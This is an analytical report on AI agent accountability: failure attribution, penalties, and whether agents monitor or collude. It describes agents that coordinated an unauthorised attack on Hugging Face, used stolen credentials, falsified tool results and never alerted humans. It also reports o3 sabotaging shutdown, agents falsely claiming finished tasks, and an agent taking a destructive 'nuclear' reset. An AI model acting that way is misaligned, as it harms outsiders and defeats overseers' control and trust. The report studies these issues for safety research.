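AI agents make the problem worse because, unlike officials, they can multiply and disappear. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. It starts 17 copies of itself, consults other companies' models and delegates some of the work to small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI calls because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, the other systems report that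 they followed their instructions, and nobody will claim the agent that approved the connection.

### How well software finds the agent at fault

Researchers have been trying to automate the search for the responsible agent since 2025. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents worked on one task. Three experts read the logs and marked which agent was responsible and the step where it made its decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several, the earliest counts.

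In the loading dock example, that rule would pick the scheduling agent because its mistake came first. This is useful to a developer who wants one place to start repairs, but it is a doubtful way to assign blame, since the routing agent had the last chance to prevent the injury.

The experts found the work hard too. Each spent between 23 and 31 hours on it and was unsure about 15% to 30% of the annotations. The best automated method named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. Most of the teams were small, which makes the first figure less impressive. *POIROT* (2026) gives the team sizes for 121 of the runs: 23 had two agents, 89 had three and 9 had four. Picking an agent at random in those runs would be right about 36% of the time.

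Newer models are better at attributing failures. The table compares four methods on the same collection of failures. An algorithm assembled the teams in the "generated" runs, while the "hand-built" runs all come from one carefully designed system with five agents. The two upper rows come from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) and the two lower from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), so the settings may differ slightly.

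| Method | Generated: agent | Generated: step | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text signal | 27.8% | 12.7% | 65.5% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 42.9% | 30.2% | 50.0% | 17.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, reading step by step | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 with influence graphs | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

The simple text signal is based only on error messages, repetition and drift from the task. It does worse than chance on the generated teams, but on the 58 hand-built runs it identifies the right agent in one more run than Opus 5 does with the best method in the table. It identifies the right step in only about one run in six, so it often identifies the right agent but the wrong step. A penalty would then fall on the responsible agent without showing it what to change.

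Larger benchmarks also have problems. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). Its makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so the cause of each failure is known. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the collection, the agents recorded no reasoning after the inserted error. In that part, choosing the last step that contains reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. High scores on such runs are therefore weak evidence that a judge can work out what went wrong.

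*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out runs with only one agent because programs already trace nearly all of those failures correctly. The difficulty therefore arises when several agents contribute to a failure, as Thompson's account of officials would suggest. Some researchers now doubt that every failure has a single culprit, and *RecordRoute* (2026) lists a benchmark, MP-Bench, for failures whose attribution is ambiguous.

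All of these tests are easier than a dispute between companies would be. The agents belong to one team, the investigator has the whole log, and no agent tries to hide what it did. Arbel and colleagues expect even owners who mean no harm to prefer agents that are hard to trace, because a traceable agent exposes them to liability.

### Identifiers and activity records

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each action to a human principal, much as banks have to know who is behind an account. "Thick" identification sorts agents into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals. Thin identification is enough for the human-only view, but agents also need thick identification to hold one another accountable.

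Most proposals so far concern thin identification. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that each agent carry an identifier traceable to a human principal and that operators log what it does. The legal scholar Noam Kolt also recommends real-time surveillance. Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared protocols, like the internet's, for tying actions to identities, reporting incidents and reversing harmful actions.

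These ideas were still mostly proposals in 2026. In February the American standards agency NIST announced an initiative that prioritises agent identity and authorisation, so there was no common standard yet. A month later Arbel and colleagues reported little progress on thick identification. The reporting duty that Australia announced in November would apply to AI companies, so it would help trace harm to an owner but not to a particular agent.

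An identifier also has to resist impersonation. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a handful of agents their own email accounts, chat channels, files and control of a computer, and let twenty researchers try to break them for two weeks. One researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe it, but they checked by asking an account that the impostor would have controlled if the claim were true.

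Several agents in the study also reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which a log can expose. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that TraceElephant, the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), even stores what the agent could see at every step.

### What a penalty falls on

Once the log identifies an agent, a penalty could apply to the running instance, the model, the agent's account or its owner. Shutting down the instance may achieve nothing, because its task was probably over before anyone complained. Withdrawing the model affects every instance of it, including thousands that work for people who had no part in the harm. Freezing the account takes away the agent's money, permissions and reputation. Fining the owner penalizes a person whom a court can find again.

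Arbel and colleagues use the example of twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why the choice matters. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not stop Betty from misbehaving. If instead both twins are content as long as either of them prospers, Anna will confess to everything and pass her savings to Betty, so only a penalty on both will work. Which case two instances of a model resemble depends on their goals, which nobody can yet determine reliably.

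There is a little evidence on how models treat their own copies. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when it was told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when they read that they had no other copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend concern for themselves to their copies, in which case ending one instance would hardly be a penalty. But the models may just have been reacting to more dramatic wording, and o3 is now an old model.

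### How a penalty could change conduct

A penalty can change an agent's conduct most directly when the agent anticipates it. The agent learns during a task that an action carries a penalty, counts this against the action and chooses differently. Arbel and colleagues think any capable agent will do so if the penalty hinders its goals, even if its training gave it no respect for the law.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (October 2026) tested agents that could cheat on a task for a better score. A cue meant to restrain them cut cheating by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43% but had no effect on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which had cited deterrence most often when they declined to cheat in hypothetical questions. An agent's statement that it would fear a penalty is therefore weak evidence that a penalty would stop it. The agents also described their cheating in ordinary language, and an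 agent that does not classify its act as cheating may not connect it with the penalty.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) ran twelve models as chatbots that handle purchases for a company. Under identical conditions, the models' rates of compliance with a regulation differed by 46 percentage points. Some models obeyed however the regulation was worded, while others broke it when the penalty was low or the wording was not a command. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' own descriptions of their training predicted which models would obey. Raising a fine can only influence the second group, because the first was already obeying.

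A penalty can also change an agent's conduct through stored memory, if the agent writes down what happened and reads it before the next task. But the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could edit their own memory files and operating instructions, so they could have deleted the record of a penalty. An agent may also draw the wrong lesson from what it stores.

Retraining does not depend on the agent's memory. Developers give a model low scores for bad conduct and use those scores to change the model itself. In Alqithami's simulations, directly changing how agents decide reduced violations, while extra penalties did not. But a model may learn something narrower than its developers intended. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a puppy that learns not to urinate in the living room and concludes that the bedroom is allowed.

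An owner who has paid a penalty for an agent's misconduct may withdraw the agent or restrict what it can do. This works even if the agent understands nothing, but it fails if the owner replaces the agent with another copy of the same model under the same instructions.

### How large a penalty must be

In the four-agent public-goods game, an agent gains 0.5 by keeping its unit instead of contributing it. A fine *F* deters a selfish agent if the expected loss is at least as large as this gain. If the chance of detection is *p*, the condition is

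*p × F ≥ 0.5*

With a 25% chance of detection, the fine must be at least 2 to offset the 0.5 an agent gains by withholding. Making the agent compensate the other three for their total loss of 1.5 is not enough, because the expected penalty is only 0.375. Compensation alone deters withholding only if the chance of detection is at least a third.

Mistakes in tracing raise the necessary fine. If a contributor also runs a risk *q* of paying the fine for something it did not do, then withholding adds only *p − q* to its risk. The condition becomes

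*(p − q) × F ≥ 0.5*

With *p* still at 25%, a 5% risk of wrongful punishment raises the minimum fine to 2.5, and a 15% risk raises it to 5. If contributors and withholders are equally likely to be fined, no fine deters withholding.

Penalties deter even less if an agent can return under another name. Suppose a new identity costs 0.4. An agent fined 2, or even 200, can abandon its old account and pay 0.4 instead. Its expected loss is then 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, less than the 0.5 it gained. Better detection would not help, because even an agent certain to be caught would lose only 0.4, which is still less than its gain. Arbel and colleagues say that starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity.

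The remedy is to make new identities expensive. At a 25% chance of detection, replacing an old one must cost an agent at least 2 units. Each agent could put down a deposit of 2 units and forfeit it if caught. But an agent starts a round with only 1 unit, so its owner would have to supply the deposit. The group could instead make newcomers sit out two rounds. An excluded agent ends each round with 1 unit instead of the 2 it could have had by cooperating, so sitting out two rounds also costs it 2 units. Honest newcomers would lose these 2 units too, whereas they would get a deposit back.

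### When agents can punish or rate one another

The calculation assumes that agents weigh their losses correctly and that the group punishes the right member. Recent experiments cast doubt on both assumptions.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (July 2026) tested ways of lowering a seller's reputation when buyers complain. Because some complaints are false, the system tolerates a certain number before it lowers the reputation. The researchers calculated how much a perfectly rational seller could lie without exceeding that number. The harm to buyers would be 0.023 on the study's scale, rising to 0.088 if the chance of detection fell to 30%, and to 0.125 if the rate of false complaints rose from 5% to 20%.

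A language-model seller instructed to exploit the tolerance could not judge how much to lie, and it lied so much that it ruined its reputation. Harm to buyers still reached 0.24 to 0.35 under a rule that counts every excess complaint, and 0.52 to 0.71 under one that reacts only when complaints cross a threshold. The first rule seems to have limited the harm by reducing the seller's business, since it did not deter the seller from lying.

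A month earlier, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had compared people and language-model agents in a four-player public-goods game, in which each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player. After seeing the contributions, players could pay to punish one another. This option raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, while the agents' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size.

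The agents punished the wrong players, giving more punishment to those who contributed more, so *p − q* was probably negative and larger fines would have made matters worse. Revenge does not explain this, because the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with what it gave in the next. In the models where the pattern was strongest, it was also already there in round one. The researchers ruled out the wording as the cause by trying four names for the same sanction.

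Gossip among agents has worked better than fines. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (February 2026) tested self-interested agents that wrote messages about one another's conduct, with no fixed scores. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises the result as showing that such gossip can sustain cooperation if each agent reads the others' messages before acting. Earlier reputation experiments had needed a favourable start. One from 2024 depended on its initial conditions, and another, RepuNet, included altruistic agents from the beginning.

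Gossip succeeds where punishment failed, possibly because it does not require an agent to decide whom to fine or by how much. But it depends on true messages and on agents keeping the same names. Greater reasoning ability does not guarantee cooperation either. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 study, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became free riders in public-goods games.

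Blame from humans can also change an agent's conduct too easily. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent called Ash published researchers' names without their consent. A researcher complained and rejected every remedy as insufficient. Ash removed the names, then deleted memories, disclosed files and finally agreed to leave the server. An agent that gives in to whoever complains most persistently does not distinguish legitimate claims from illegitimate ones.

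### The agent that kept a secret

Ash also harmed its owner, Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, emailed Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash agreed but then revealed that a secret existed, so Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting messages. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" solution. She approved, and did so again when Ash asked a second time.

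Ash then wiped its email setup and lost access to its mail. Chris, who had to reinstall everything, replied "You broke my toy". Ash had reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

The harm was easy to trace because the laboratory had the full conversation. But Shapira and colleagues leave open who is to blame. They list five candidates: Natalie, who made the request; Ash, which carried it out; Chris, who had set no access controls; the developers of the agent software, who allowed unrestricted commands; and the company whose training produced a model that gives way to such pressure.

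A penalty on Ash would have achieved the least. It had no money to lose, and its memory was already reinforcing the conduct a penalty was meant to discourage. When Chris asked it the next day to post a summary of what had happened, it wrote that "Nuclear options work". Another agent then put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials, although Natalie had asked for the deletion herself. If other agents had relied on that list, they would have punished Ash for an offence it did not commit.

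The people involved were better placed to prevent a repeat. The damage here was part of a test, but in ordinary use Chris would have a strong claim against Natalie, who twice approved a drastic step on a system that was not hers. Chris could easily have prevented the wipe by requiring his own consent for any reset, so he would have to answer for the loss if it had destroyed a third person's mail. The model's developer has more to answer for if the same pressure works on many owners' agents, because no single owner can correct that. Ash could give an account of what it did, but someone would have to check it against the server.

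### Owner liability and limited personhood

These considerations favour making owners liable in most cases. Owners can't shed their identity for 0.4, and they can restrict, retrain or replace an agent whether or not it responds to penalties. Holding them liable also avoids the dispute over whether it is fitting to punish something that cannot suffer.

Arbel and colleagues argue that holding owners liable for what their AI agents do is not enough. They imagine a law that could hold a shop liable for an employee's murderous rampage, but not the employee. The shop could sometimes have prevented the rampage through better hiring or supervision, but often only the employee could have, by refraining. Similarly, a careful owner may be unable to foresee what an AI agent will do, and checking its every decision would defeat the purpose of having one.

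Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Only actions that bear its digital certificate would count as its own, and the law would require it to disclose its owners. The agents in charge would need its money and computing power to pursue whatever goals they had, so they would have reason to obey the law, share the certificate only with agents they trusted, and monitor those agents. A-corps that chose their agents badly would run out of resources and close.

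Leibo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate, so an AI agent could be subject to sanctions without having a vote or being conscious. Their precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owner is out of reach. Requiring a human owner or guardian would not help in the case they have in mind, where an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

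The comparison with ships is only partly convincing, because seizing a ship takes it away from its owner, while seizing one copy of an agent's software may leave other copies running. Seizing money works better if the A-corp has enough to cover the fine. An A-corp that holds 0.4 when a court fines it 2 loses only 0.4. This is the problem of cheap identities in another form, since an owner could put risky work into an A-corp with little money and set up a new one after each judgment. Disclosure of owners would make this easier to spot, but lawmakers would also have to require a minimum amount of capital or insurance.

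The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would instead ban companies run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would make both the agents and their owners easier to hold accountable. But their argument depends on agents protecting their resources and responding to liability, and the tests with procurement chatbots and cheating agents suggest that only some current models respond reliably to penalties. Limited personhood therefore makes most sense as an addition to owner liability, for cases where nobody can find an agent's owner or no owner could reasonably have prevented its conduct. If it replaced owner liability, companies could avoid paying for harm by acting through agents that have no money.

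### What would settle the question

An experiment could show directly whether penalties deter agents. Agents instructed to earn as much as possible would play the four-agent game many times, with a 25% chance of detection. Some would face a fine of 1 and others a fine of 3, one below and one above the minimum of 2. If agents withhold at 1 and contribute at 3, the larger fine deters them. If they contribute at both, they are following a rule regardless of the fine. If they withhold at both, neither fine deters them. The researchers would then offer new identities for 0.4. Agents that had been weighing the fine should go back to withholding, while rule-followers should keep contributing.

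The same experiment could compare fining agents with fining their owners. In some runs, a human owner would pay the fines and could change the agent's instructions or replace it. In others, the fines would come out of the agent's own account and no human could step in. If violations fell only when owners could act, penalties on agents would add little to owner liability, and the human-only view would lead to the better practical policy. The case for sanctions between agents would be much stronger if violations fell just as far without owners stepping in, and stayed low when the same agents moved to an unfamiliar game with a different penalty.

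## Whether AI agents would check one another or side together

A fine has no effect unless somebody notices the offence and objects. Supporters of the community view and the procedural view expect AI agents to do much of this themselves, since people cannot watch so many fast-working agents. Defenders of the human-only view have reason to doubt this, because two agents that compete for a loading dock will readily complain about each other but may keep quiet if both would gain by cheating a third party.

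### The sceptics' case

*What if there are lots of different AIs?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that having many AIs would not protect people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to end up with strange, unintended goals, because developers grow them through training and cannot choose their goals precisely. A thousand AIs with slightly different strange goals would be no safer than one, they argue, because people would be safe only if at least some of the AIs wanted them to flourish. They concede that if one AI in ten were good, the good ones might make a deal that gave people a tenth of the universe, but they think developers are nowhere near that rate.

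How much it helps to have many AIs depends on whether each turns out well or badly independently of the others. If each has a separate 10% chance of caring about people, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, a thousand AIs raise the chance only to about 0.1%. But if a training method has a 10% chance of working for every AI and otherwise works for none, a thousand AIs trained that way are no safer than one.

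In a second argument, If Anyone Builds It's *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares AIs set to watch each other to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The children can use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot, but only until the sociopaths can seize the chest. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for reporting a plot, 5 if the plot succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent keeps quiet if it thinks the plot has more than a 20% chance of success, so the same reward protects people less as the agents become more capable.

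Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger would be greatest if people used such AIs to help build a superintelligence that truly served humanity, because the AIs would be about to lose their last chance at power. They also doubt that anyone could find suitable monitors, which would have to be clever enough to see through other AIs' tricks without being clever enough to be dangerous. They add that separately trained models can already send one another secret messages.

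The argument includes little about how the plotters would come to trust one another. A plot among agents with different goals is a bargain, so private information or unreliable promises can wreck it, as they can a deal over dock time. But agents that could inspect each other's code and make binding promises would overcome these obstacles. The same tools that would let them settle disputes peacefully would also let them conspire, so the sceptics' case is stronger for advanced AIs than for current ones.

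### Using agents against agents

The opposing view is that a varied population of independent agents is the best available defence against malicious ones. Its proponents argue that some agents will be malicious because of their training or their owners, and that people alone react too slowly to stop them. OpenAI recommended something close to this in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack. It advised organisations to use several independent safeguards, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them, and to have their own AI agents search constantly for weaknesses.

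A monitor that cares only about doing its job well can be a useful defender even if it doesn't care about humanity, as long as its job is to report intruders. Railton's AI allies would also object to harm without being assigned to look for it.

This defence works only if the agents do not all fail in the same way, some of those that could notice a plot refuse to join it, and people act on their warnings. The sceptics have to assume that AIs will be able to make and keep a bargain that excludes people, and that training will produce almost no AIs that care about people. They are mainly concerned with AIs much more capable than today's, so the behaviour of current agents cannot refute them, but it can show whether the defence already works in easier conditions.

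### Three kinds of moral agent

The kind of agent doing the checking also matters. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) distinguishes three kinds of artificial moral agent and argues that each brings its own dangers.

An *Inhuman* agent learns or follows moral rules without understanding them as people do. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes an AI that tries only to satisfy people's preferences about the future, which it infers from their behaviour. Since human history contains both genocide and resistance to genocide, the AI would infer conflicting preferences. Russell suggests that it ignore preferences for the suffering of others. But if programmers define suffering as visible distress, the AI might free every prisoner and stop parents from sending a misbehaving child to their room. The programmers could build in flexibility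 or let the AI learn it, but Arvan argues that neither would reliably prevent inhumane behaviour. He has similar doubts about Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, an AI that pursues what humanity would want after long reflection.

A *Better-Human* agent understands morality somewhat as people do, but with corrections for human error. Arvan argues that removing some errors could magnify others. A *Human-Like* agent has a moral psychology like ours, so it would probably repeat our moral failures. It might also be conscious and have interests of its own, in which case it should have rights and freedoms similar to ours. Arvan calls the problem that would then arise, how to give people and AIs each a morally appropriate amount of control over the other, the New Control Problem. He thinks solving it would require what Hume and Rawls called the circumstances of justice, the conditions under which fair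 cooperation makes sense. One of these is rough equality of power, which would be hard to maintain with AIs far more capable than people.

Each kind could also make a poor monitor. An Inhuman monitor that looked for visible distress would report the child's parents and overlook a stolen password. A Human-Like monitor might keep quiet out of loyalty to its colleagues. Arvan's trilemma does not rule out a mixed group, though, since monitors with different faults could catch one another's mistakes. Current language models do not clearly fit any of his categories. They learn from human writing, but nobody has shown that they have a human-like moral psychology.

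### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use one particular flaw to break into a program. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

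About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers entered its production systems and copied private data.

Most of the agents on the message board were stuck on their tasks. According to OpenAI, the benchmark has 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents therefore looked for a way to get a passing score without solving the task. They thought an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, though OpenAI had not set up any such check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked.

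Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
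| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not check these labels in detail. Still, the table suggests that most agents joined because they expected the attack to help with their own task, and that fewer were following another agent's lead.

### Who objected

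Many of the agents knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

Before the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them soon joined it. Some agents kept working on their own tasks, so those that didn't join did not necessarily object.

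Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that concluded another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and refused on moral grounds to join the attack. A second agent decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials.

In the clearest case of one agent stopping another, an agent had found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and wanted to ask for access. It wondered whether this would be manipulating a real person, and it asked the board to approve or veto the email. Another agent vetoed it as unwanted contact or social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. An agent could therefore change another's behaviour by objecting, even in the middle of an attack, though it may have helped that the first agent had asked for a judgment.

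None of the agents told a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered it. One agent thought reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another saw no way to report because the conversation had no user, and it did not look for another way. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were a proper authority. One agent that saw a private key in a log posted on the board to call for urgent containment, which meant appealing to the group carrying out the attack.

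A warning might not have been enough anyway, because agents' reports of wrongdoing are of little use if nobody has the job of acting on them. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

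### What the agents checked instead

The agents monitored one another closely when their project was at stake. They assigned owners to shared files, put work on hold and set deadlines for vetoes. When one agent failed to look after a file, another waited as long as the group had in an earlier case, announced a countdown and took over only after nobody objected. The first agent later returned and thanked it. Agents apologised for false alarms and corrected one another's bad predictions. After one agent posted under another's name by mistake, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had written them.

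These safeguards did not always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes on a high-stakes step, received none and went ahead. Others ignored holds or overwrote one another's work. But the agents had developed, without a designer, much of what the procedural view recommends, including rules about who could object and records of who had said what. Such procedures protect only those who have a say in them, and these helped the agents attack Hugging Face, which had no say.

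The agents also showed regard for one another. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might help the rest. One had promised to run such an experiment but tried to put it off. When another agent urged it to keep its word, it reasoned that fairness required it to go ahead, and it appears to have done so. Supporters of the community view would welcome such regard in agents that also cared about outsiders, but here it made the group more effective at harming others, which makes this a case of collusion.

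Some agents tampered with the evidence needed to hold them accountable, falsifying tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small tests, and the agents mostly wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Even so, an operator who relied on those records could have misjudged what an agent had done.

### How far the incident supports the sceptics

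One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The attack supports the claim that agents will side together against an outsider when they expect to benefit. But it does not show the kind of bargain Yudkowsky and Soares fear, in which AIs divide power among themselves and leave people with nothing. These agents were trying to get passing scores, and they rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

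Their training also made cooperation more likely. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It gave the agents a tool for this, but during training some also learned to communicate through unauthorised channels. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the most serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply over time. The agents may also have taken messages from peers as instructions. Agents trained to refuse improper requests from peers might behave differently, but nobody has tested that here.

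OpenAI's later experiments offer some support for the defence. The company's coding product has a review mode in which a separate model checks risky actions before they happen. In preliminary tests on records from the attack, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record. Adding the product's normal instructions and software also reduced the agents' tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level.

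The reviewer was better placed to object than the agents on the board, because objecting was its job and it had no impossible task of its own to pass. These results favour assigning reviewers over hoping that peers will speak up. But OpenAI was testing its own product on an attack that had already happened, and the agents involved were not trying to fool that reviewer. An agent that knew about the reviewer might try to evade it or persuade it to cooperate.

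### Whether models report or shield other models

The investigation accidentally tested whether a model would expose another model's misconduct. Wijk and colleagues could not read all of the more than one thousand transcripts, most of which were extremely long, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. About 5% of the attackers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacker submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because it had been approved on the message board.

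The investigators found no evidence that either analyst was deliberately protecting the attacker, and poor judgment would explain both accounts. They say they might not have noticed if GPT-5.6 Sol had lied. Even without intending to, an analyst that shares a wrongdoer's blind spots can shield it. The low number of agents that considered telling a human comes from the same kind of analysis, so it could be an underestimate. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the published report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

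Agents sometimes report one another, though not always correctly, as with Ash's undeserved "arrest". A useful watcher has to report the guilty and leave the innocent alone. Language-model agents also failed to do this when experimenters let them punish one another.

### Whether dividing the work weakens objections

Agents sometimes fail to object because none of them treats the problem as its responsibility. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens in people, who are often less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. *AI Agents Lose Moral Compass*, a newsletter article, applies the idea to Anthropic research on teams of agents with separate roles. The teams did better on business goals than a single well-aligned agent doing the same job, but they behaved less ethically. The article includes no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

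Simply adding agents should make an objection more likely. Suppose one agent objects to a harmful plan half the time. If five agents each object with probability *q*, independently of one another, the chance that at least one objects is

*1 − (1 − q)⁵*

This falls below one half only when *q* is below about 13%. Dividing the work must therefore either make each agent much less likely to object or make objections easier for the team to ignore. The calculation also assumes that the agents decide independently, which copies of one model may not do.

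According to the newsletter, agents in separate roles don't see the whole moral problem. One may deal only with costs and another only with speed, so neither sees the harm their choices cause together. If the cause is missing information, giving every agent the full plan might fix it. If agents that know the full plan still keep quiet because others are involved, the cause is closer to diffusion of responsibility in people. An experiment could distinguish these causes by giving some teams the full plan, giving agents in other teams only the parts they need, and having single agents judge the same plan.

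The Hugging Face attack points towards the second explanation, because many agents knew that the attack was out of scope and one cited its peers as a reason to continue. But nobody knows how many of them would have done the same alone. Agents can evidently take this kind of unauthorized action without peers encouraging them. In May, during training, an agent that could not find a file it needed used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credentials to search for it.

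### Why copies make weak witnesses

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They also had similar tasks and the same reason to want the scorer fooled. Their agreement therefore shows much less about AI agents in general than one might expect from 700 agents.

If each of the 1,200 agents on the board had independently had a 1% chance of telling a human, the chance that none would was about 1 in 170,000. None did, so either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or their decisions were not independent, as could happen if copies of one model all overlooked the same option.

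Statisticians can estimate how many independent observations a group of similar ones is worth. If any two of *n* agents' choices have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number is

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

With a correlation of 0.1, 1,200 agents count as about 10 independent agents, and with a correlation of 0.5, as only two. Nobody has measured the correlation in this case, but there are signs that the agents thought alike. They often understood each other's cryptic messages immediately, and the investigators suspect this was because they were copies of the same or similar models. Two agents also apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart.

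By the same reasoning, a company that has a thousand copies of one model monitor one another gets many checks but few independent judgments. Copies can still disagree if they have different information or roles, as the vetoed email suggests. But if the model has never learned to recognise a certain harm, adding more copies will not help detect it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part in the attack. On 19 July, agents running on a third OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal system. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. This suggests that the tendency to communicate is not unique to one model, but it does not show what agents from rival companies would do if they met.

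### A test with different agents

A proper test would use agents from several developers and first check how different they are. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 of 100 harmful acts. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss about one of the same acts. If they both miss the same eight, the second monitor will catch only two that the first missed. Agents from different developers might still make the same mistakes, since Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values become more alike as the models improve.

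The agents could then work in pairs at the loading dock, with one proposing to leave a near-accident out of the safety log to improve the team's score. The other could agree, object or tell a human supervisor through a channel it knows how to use. Without such a channel, as in the Hugging Face case, an agent might stay silent only because it did not know whom to tell. Some proposals should be harmless, so that an agent that reports everything does not pass as a good watcher.

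To test for shielding, the researchers would compare how an agent treats copies of itself with how it treats other models that do the same thing. If a model reports 60% of other models' cover-ups but only 20% of those by its own copies, it is either protecting the copies or failing to see what they did wrong. The researchers could find out which by asking the model privately whether each act was wrong. If it recognises the wrong but does not report it, it is shielding the copy.

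The agents' incentives would also need to vary between runs. In some runs both would gain from the cover-up, and in others the watcher's principal would be the company whose workers were at risk. If agents reported cover-ups only when their own side stood to lose, rivalry would explain the reports, and the protection would disappear whenever both sides could profit at someone else's expense. Agents that reported even when it lowered their own score would be much stronger evidence for the defence. The sceptics could still reply that more capable agents might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.
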